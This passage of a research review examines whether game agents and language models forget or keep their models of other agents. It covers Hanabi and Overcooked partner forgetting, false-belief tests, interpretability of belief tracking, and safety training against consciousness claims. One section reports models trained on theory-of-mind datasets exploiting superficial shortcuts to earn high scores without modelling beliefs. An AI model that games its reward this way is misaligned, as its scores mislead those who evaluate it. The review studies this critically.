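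An agent can lose to an old version of itself without having forgotten anything about that version. For example, an agent learning rock-paper-scissors by self-play might start with rock, learn paper to beat rock, and then learn scissors to beat paper. It now loses to its first version, though it may still be able to play paper and have only stopped choosing it. In StarCraft, the agent can scout and respond to what it sees, so a loss could come from a worse model of that opponent, a lost counter-strategy, or a new style of play that happens to be vulnerable, and the win rate alone doesn't show which.

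### Forgetting a partner's conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, depends more directly on shared understanding. Players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only a limited number of hints, so they need conventions about what a hint means. One pair might treat a hint about a card's colour as "play this now", while another treats it as "keep this". Agents that learn by self-play often can't cooperate with agents from other training runs, even if the runs used the same method with different random starts.

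In Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021), *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, an agent that already played Hanabi trained with five frozen partners in turn. The partners came from a pool of more than 100, and in the harder version the learner began with low scores alongside them. If $a_{l,j}$ is the learner's score with partner $j$ after training with partner $l$, its forgetting of that partner by stage $t$ is

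$$f_j^t=\max_{l<t} a_{l,j}-a_{t,j}$$

which is the drop from its best earlier score. Scores run from 0 to 1 and correspond to 0 to 25 points in the game.

Nekoei and colleagues tested the learner with each partner both before and after a few training steps with that partner. The table gives averages over five runs of the harder version. Adam is the optimiser that AdamW builds on, and SGD takes plain gradient steps.

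| Training method | Score, direct → after brief retraining | Forgetting, direct → after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No protection, Adam | 0.39 → 0.52 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Replay, Adam | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.26 → 0.20 |
| Online elastic weight consolidation, Adam | 0.55 → 0.63 | 0.28 → 0.17 |
| No protection, SGD | 0.52 → 0.52 | 0.15 → 0.14 |
| Replay, SGD | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.05 → 0.04 |
| All partners together, Adam | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0 → 0 |
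| All partners together, SGD | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0 → 0 |

Without protection against forgetting, the learner trained with Adam lost an average of 15 of the 25 points it had been able to score with an earlier partner. The losses were much smaller with SGD, but the learner had also learned its partners' conventions less well, so it had less to forget. Even when it trained with all the partners together, it reached only 0.50 with SGD, compared with 0.70 with Adam.

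#### What the brief retraining adds

This is the closest these studies come to a relearning test. With Adam and no protection, a few updates cut measured forgetting by about a quarter, from 0.60 to 0.44, so most of the lost skill did not return quickly. Going from 10 updates to 50 improved the final score considerably, but further updates added little.

That still does not measure savings, because a skilled Hanabi player would also improve after 50 updates with a partner it had never played with. Nekoei and colleagues tracked scores with partners the learner had not yet played with, but they used them to measure transfer, not as a control for relearning. With SGD, the few updates changed almost nothing, so they were probably too small for the test to reveal much either way.

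The slow part of the recovery does not prove erasure, because some of Jain and colleagues' models also relearned slowly but still did better than their control.

#### Specific knowledge lost, general skill gained

Even as learners forgot particular partners, they could become better at working with agents in general. One learner, trained with replay, was tested with 20 agents from a range of training methods. Its average score rose from about 8.2 points before training with its sequence of partners to 16.3 afterwards. Its score with a copy of itself fell from 23.9 to 20.9, so it had replaced some of its private conventions with more widely useful play.

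When a learner started training with a new partner, its scores with partners it had not yet trained with rose at first and then fell. Nekoei and colleagues suggest that it first learned skills that transferred and then adapted too closely to its current partner. Long training with one partner might therefore damage even the general part of a learner's model of other agents, even though the training data always includes other agents.

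### Separate outputs for each partner

Tomilin and colleagues have since run a similar test in Overcooked. Their agent trained with eight partners in turn, for 100 million steps each. The partners included one that stood still, one that handled only onions, one that handled only plates, and a planner meant to resemble a human. An agent with no protection against forgetting forgot much of what it had learned each time the partner changed. In one of the four kitchens, it ended up delivering hardly any soup. Methods that penalise changes to important weights preserved much more.

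They also gave some agents a separate output layer for each partner. This helped agents whose shared layers were protected, but unprotected agents did as well or better with a single output layer. If training with a new partner harmed only the output layer, an unprotected agent that kept the old partner's output layer should still play well with that partner. The loss must therefore involve changes in the shared layers.

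This rules out the simplest form of latent retention, in which only the output layer changes. It does not show that the old features were erased, because they may only have moved, as in the animal classifier example.

Tomilin and colleagues also found that a stable score can hide a change in cooperation. In experiments with pairs of learning agents and a series of kitchens, they measured how different the two agents' actions were, from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap. With elastic weight consolidation in the easiest kitchens, forgetting was 0.01 when measured by soup deliveries but 0.58 when measured by this index. The agents still delivered soup but no longer divided the work as before. The index does not measure how well agents cooperate, since it showed no forgetting in agents trained without protection against forgetting, whose soup deliveries had collapsed. Still, a good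 score after further training does not prove that an agent has kept its model of its partner.

### What remains untested

The losses in AlphaStar, Hanabi and Overcooked are all losses of performance, which do not show whether an agent's model of other players was erased or the agent could no longer access it. The brief retraining in Hanabi comes closest to distinguishing the two, but it lacks the necessary control. Nobody seems to have probed an agent's model of its partner, continued training the agent on a task that doesn't require that model, and then probed the agent again and retrained it.

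In all three cases, other opponents or partners replaced the ones that left, so features that help with any partner stayed useful. If an agent went on to train alone, even those features would stop being useful during training. The NetHack agents forgot skills they had no chance to practise, which suggests that such an agent would perform worse with partners. But the NetHack agents had no partners, so probing them could not show whether a representation of a partner's abilities survives.

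## Models of minds in language models before and after further training

Language models are in one respect easier to study than game-playing agents, because developers have released many of them at several stages of training, so researchers can give the same test before and after a stage. Psychologists also have a standard test of whether someone can keep track of another person's beliefs.

### The false-belief test

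In the early 1980s, Wimmer and Perner told children about Maxi, who puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to a green cupboard. The children had to say where Maxi would look for it. None of those aged three to four pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. A child who goes by where the chocolate really is will choose green, so choosing blue requires a separate record of where Maxi last saw it.

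A model that always names the first location will pass a test made up only of such stories. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, therefore tested 17 open models on 192 stories from an earlier study. In half of them, the character sees the object move and so has a true belief. The model completes a sentence about where the character "thinks" the object is or where she "goes" to get it. The stories also vary in which location they mention first and last. A model's answer is whichever of the two locations it gives the higher probability. In the earlier study, people answered 83% of the false-belief questions correctly.

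### Separate records of belief and reality

Mistral-7B usually answered questions about Noor and her oat milk according to what was really in the pitcher. Zhu and colleagues tested whether its internal activity still distinguished Noor's belief from reality. They gave it each story followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and trained two probes on every attention head, one to predict whether the statement was true and the other to predict whether Noor would believe it.

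The first probe worked on many heads in all but the earliest layers. The second did no better than guessing on most heads but reached over 80% accuracy on a particular group in the middle layers.

Noor's belief has the "exclusive or" form that Hermann and Lampinen studied. If a head carried only "the statement is true" and "Noor saw the swap" as separate signals, a linear probe would score about 50%, so the model must already have combined them in those heads. But with so many heads to choose from, some will score well by chance, and a probe can't show that the model uses the information it finds.

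Zhu and colleagues tested this by shifting the activity of the best heads towards the pattern for a false statement that the character believes. They did the same with DeepSeek-7B, another small model of the time.

| Model | True-belief questions | False-belief questions | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, random shift | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, belief shift | 85% | 66% | 58% |
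| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief shift | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The last column is the most informative, because a model can't raise it just by favouring one kind of answer. In Mistral it nearly doubled, which is good evidence that these directions affect how the model reasons about beliefs. In DeepSeek the shift mostly exchanged one kind of error for another.

Pushing Mistral's activity towards "the character believes this" also changed almost nothing, while pushing it away from "this is true" raised false-belief accuracy to 49%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the signal for reality may outweigh the signal for the character's belief. If so, a model can fail the test even when it has a record of the belief, and further training could raise or lower its score by changing the balance between the two signals.

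### How a model looks up what a character believes

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model uses such a record to produce its answer. They studied three instruction-tuned models with between 14 billion and 405 billion weights. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B.

Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other does. What does Carla believe the cup contains?

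1. **Numbering.** In layers 20 to 34, the model's internal state at each name and object contains a label for its order of appearance. Bob and the bottle are "first", and Carla and the cup are "second".
2. **Binding.** Copies of these labels reach the words for the drinks, where they are clearest in layers 33 to 38. The state at "coffee" now contains "second character" and "second object", along with the drink's own label, "second drink".
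3. **Reading the question.** The question names Carla and the cup, and by layer 34 copies of their labels have reached the last position in the prompt.
4. **First lookup.** Attention compares the labels at the last position with those at each drink, finds the match at "coffee" and brings back the label "second drink". The last position holds this label in layers 34 to 52.
5. **Second lookup.** Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses that label to find the drink itself and brings back the word "coffee".

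Prakash and colleagues call each lookup a lookback. It works like a pointer in a computer program, which stores the address of some information instead of the information itself. This mechanism suits a language model because the model processes a story before it reaches the question. The model can store labelled information at the relevant words and retrieve only what the question requires.

The best evidence comes from copying activity between two stories. The second story reverses the order of the characters and objects and uses new drinks, so the right answer is its first drink, tea. When Prakash and colleagues copied the second story's activity at the last position into the original story after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the copied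 activity must have contained the label "first drink" rather than the name of any drink.

Another lookup handles what characters can see. If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob's actions, the model forms a label for that sentence in layers 10 to 23. Later words carry a copy of this label, which the model uses between layers 24 and 31 to fetch information about Bob and add what he did to what Carla knows. Prakash and colleagues are less sure about this part. They think the fetched information is Bob's own order label, but they can't confirm this using stories with only two characters.

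In most of these stories, a character who doesn't see what happened doesn't know about it, rather than holding a false belief about it. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model already answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues also found the mechanism in BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story.

Much of this mechanism is not specific to minds. A model could use the same labels and lookups to find which variable in a program holds which value, and Prakash and colleagues place their work in research on how models keep track of entities in general. Further training on code would therefore probably keep the two basic lookups in use even if no people appeared in it, though it would use the visibility lookup less.

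### Belief tracking through OLMo 2's training

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tracked performance on the false-belief test during the training of OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They searched that data and found none of the test stories. The models passed a standard grammar test very early in pretraining but did better than chance on false beliefs only after training on about an eighth of the data. The table shows accuracy at the end of pretraining, by number of weights.

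| Story and wording | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |

When the question says "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model gets nearly all false-belief questions right but only 19% of true-belief questions, because it usually names the old location whether or not the character saw the move. Its average over the two kinds of story is 56%, and a model that ignored what the character saw would average 50%. When the question says "goes", its average rises to 72%. The wording also affects the largest model, which averages 67% with "thinks" and 79% with "goes".

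Kouwenhoven and colleagues explain the effect by how people use "thinks". Someone who says "Alex thinks the shop is open" often implies that it isn't, since "knows" would fit better otherwise. A model that has learned this from text will treat "thinks" as a sign that the belief is false. To test this, they extracted the difference in internal activity between "thinks" and "goes" questions in an instruction-tuned OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights. Adding this difference to the model's activity on "goes" questions raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. For each scenario, they computed the difference from the other 11, so it contained nothing about the story being tested.

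Post-training changed these habits more than it removed an ability. Across all 17 models, instruction-tuned and reasoning models did better on average than base models. Instruction tuning partly repaired one of the weak spots, false beliefs with "goes", but reasoning training made it worse and also reduced accuracy on true beliefs.

In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning and preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) made the smaller models more accurate on false beliefs. The 32-billion-parameter model improved little on false beliefs and became much less accurate on true ones. Testing it only on false beliefs would have missed this apparent forgetting. Kouwenhoven and colleagues didn't probe the models before and after post-training, so the lower scores could reflect a stronger bias towards one answer rather than a loss of belief tracking.

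### Safety training and the attribution of minds

Developers often train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious or have feelings, partly because such claims can reinforce a user's delusions. In people, attributing mental states to oneself is part of theory of mind, so this training penalises something close to an agent model and might also damage a chatbot's ability to reason about others.

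Kim, Street and colleagues at Google tested this in two 2026 studies of the same three small models from 2024, one from the Llama 3 family and two from Gemma 2. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* was published in March, and *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* followed in July. Both compared each model's normal answers with its answers when the researchers reversed the effect of safety training.

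Theory-of-mind scores barely changed after the reversal. MoToMQA has true-or-false questions about characters' thoughts and wishes, and HI-ToM has questions about where characters believe objects are, including what they believe about one another's beliefs. The table gives the change in percentage points. The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the reversal had no effect.

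| Test | March study | July study |
|---|---|---|
| MoToMQA | +2.38 (p = .485) | −1.43 (p = .539) |
| HI-ToM | −4.17 (p = .063) | +0.17 (p = .866) |

The tests were small, with 70 questions in MoToMQA and 200 in HI-ToM, so they can't rule out a modest effect. If each model answered each question once, the July changes amount to three fewer correct answers out of 210 and one more out of 600. The July result for MoToMQA is consistent with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 3, and the March result for HI-ToM came close to statistical significance. The two studies also share a team, models and most of their methods, so they are not independent replications.

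Attribution of minds changed much more. The July study found that the models' average rating of their own mind rose from 2.17 to 4.77 on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings also rose for chatbots in general (from 2.41 to 4.39), for technology such as cars and robots (from 1.88 to 3.66) and for animals (from 4.04 to 5.59). The change for humans, from 7.00 to 7.57, was not statistically significant. Belief in ghosts, karma and other supernatural things rose slightly.

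The procedure taught the models no new opinions about minds, so their tendency to attribute minds had probably survived safety training and been suppressed. That would be latent retention under a penalty. But while the smaller Gemma model's rating of its own consciousness rose from 1.88 to 7.56, the larger model's rose only from 0.00 to 0.15. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues pushed the larger model towards claiming consciousness, and its rating rose to 5.98, but that experiment could have added the attitude rather than uncovered it. A greater tendency to agree might also explain part of the pattern, since it would raise a model's ratings for cars, oceans and ghosts as well as for itself.

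The stable theory-of-mind scores do not establish whether safety training damaged a model's theory of mind. If the training had erased part of it, reversing the training's effect on behaviour would not bring that part back, and the score would stay the same. Researchers would need to compare the score with one from before safety training.

The team made one comparison between earlier and later weights, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. They measured the angles between the model's internal direction for safe responses and its directions for attributing minds to non-humans and for reasoning correctly about characters' mental states. The average angle for attributing minds to non-humans widened from 100° to 110°, so the model had come to represent such attributions as more opposed to safe behaviour. The average angle for reasoning about mental states stayed at 86°.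 This suggests that safety training did not target theory of mind for suppression, though the angle does not measure how well the model reasons.

Kim and colleagues add that when they began their work, suppressing claims of consciousness reduced theory-of-mind performance in every model they examined, but this changed with each new release. They call the later retention of theory of mind an engineering accomplishment. Developers may therefore have preserved the ability by changing how they trained the models. If so, the newer results are a poor guide to what happens when nobody tries to preserve it.

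### When training on minds teaches shortcuts

Training data can be full of people's beliefs without requiring a model to represent them. Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a model with 7 billion weights by reinforcement learning on three sets of theory-of-mind questions, alone and in combination. Scores on the trained sets rose steeply, for example from 27% to over 90% on questions about conversations that people join and leave. The trained models scored between 57% and 62% on OpenToM, a set they had not trained on, close to the original model's 59%. Scores showed no real improvement even on a different type of question about the same conversations.

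The results on Hi-ToM, which the Google studies also used, suggest what the models had learned. A first-order Hi-ToM question is about where Anna thinks an object is, and a second-order question is about where Anna thinks Ben thinks it is. A fourth-order question involves four people.

| Training questions | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
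| First order | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Fourth order | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| First to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

Before this training, the model generally did worse on higher orders, as we'd expect. After training on only the first three orders, it did best on the fourth. Sarangi and Salam conclude that it exploited patterns in the way the stories were written.

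Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that the answer to a Hi-ToM question is nearly always the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left the room. Anyone who follows this rule can ignore everyone else's beliefs and still answer 95% of all Hi-ToM questions correctly, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

That rule can't explain the whole table. It should also work on most first-order questions, yet accuracy on them fell from 65.8% to 35.0% in the model trained only on fourth-order questions. The model must have learned something narrower, and training on one kind of theory-of-mind question caused forgetting on another, the simplest kind of question about beliefs.

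Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of eight popular datasets, including all three that Sarangi and Salam used for training. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on one of the flawed datasets, ExploreToM. Its score on ExploreToM rose from 49.5% to more than 93%, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 38.5% to less than 33%. A model with 7 billion weights showed the same pattern, and supervised training did as much harm as reinforcement learning, so the data probably caused the problem.

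Training worked much better on datasets that had passed the audit. Reinforcement learning with written-out reasoning raised the larger model's score on OpenToM from 46% to 89%, compared with 83% for supervised training, and Zhong and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to other datasets. Sarangi and Salam's failure may therefore be due more to their training data than to the small size of their models. However, the audit looks for superficial word patterns and for rules that a language model can propose, so it could miss a subtler shortcut.

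The shortcut experiments resemble the case where other agents are present but irrelevant. The stories still contain people with beliefs, but a language model can earn the same reward by following the rule without modelling those beliefs, much as the networks whose in-context learning faded could rely on memorised labels instead. Neither team probed the language models for the characters' beliefs or measured how fast they relearned the lost skill, so training could have erased the model of those beliefs or left it in place but unused.

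The way a model stores its ability to track beliefs might also make that ability fragile. Wu and colleagues (2025), cited by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, isolated subnetworks that seem to specialise in false-belief reasoning. If belief tracking depends heavily on a limited set of weights, further training could disrupt it by altering those weights, even if the rest of the model hardly changed. Repairing them might then restore the ability just as easily.

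### The confound of continued use

A language model still uses its models of other minds during chat training. Suppose a user writes, "My program keeps deleting the wrong file. How do I turn off autosave?" The user believes autosave is to blame, but the program may have a different fault. If so, an assistant that represents the user's belief separately from what the program does can correct the belief and fix the problem. An assistant that only explains how to turn off autosave is less helpful and will tend to earn a lower reward.

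Post-training may itself give a model practice at tracking beliefs, which is a serious confound for nearly all the evidence on language models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues discuss a proposal by van Duijn and colleagues (2023) that post-training works like the social pressures behind human communication, because it rewards a model for coordinating with the user's intentions. In their March study, Kim and colleagues describe theory of mind as critical for understanding what users need. If belief tracking survives or improves after post-training, the reason may be this continued practice. The same problem would arise if the cooking agent were tested on whether it still models its partners after more games with partners.

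The confound also affects the results on safety training. The safety-trained models had learned both to help users and to avoid certain answers, so the same post-training could penalise claims about the model's own mind and reward attention to the user's. We would expect stable theory-of-mind scores from that combination, and these scores give no information about an agent model that is no longer useful.

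Training on mathematics or code alone would be a better test, but there seem to be no published results comparing false-belief reasoning before and after such training. Reasoning training is closer to this test because it often uses mathematics and code problems with checkable answers. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' comparison, the reasoning models did worse than base models in some conditions, which is consistent with a partial loss of flexible belief tracking. But these models had usually been through other stages of post-training too, and the comparison did not isolate the effect of the last stage.

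A cleaner experiment could take two copies of an open base model such as OLMo 2 and train one further on code and formal proofs, and the other on the same amount of text in which people's beliefs matter. Researchers would test each copy on true and false beliefs with both wordings, probe it for characters' beliefs, and then compare how quickly the two copies relearned whatever they lost.

Measuring savings would also require the usual control, in this case a model that had never learned to track beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest pretraining a model on text without the standard false-belief stories, to test whether those stories cause the effect of "thinks". That model could not serve as the control, because it would still learn about false beliefs from novels, news and conversations.

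The code and mathematics would need filtering too, because comments in programs often explain what another programmer might misunderstand, and mathematics problems often feature people who know different things. Even after filtering, code would still exercise the general lookups that Prakash and colleagues found, and those alone could produce a good score on simple stories. Measuring the visibility lookup would reveal more, because formal proofs and most programs rarely require a model to track who saw what.
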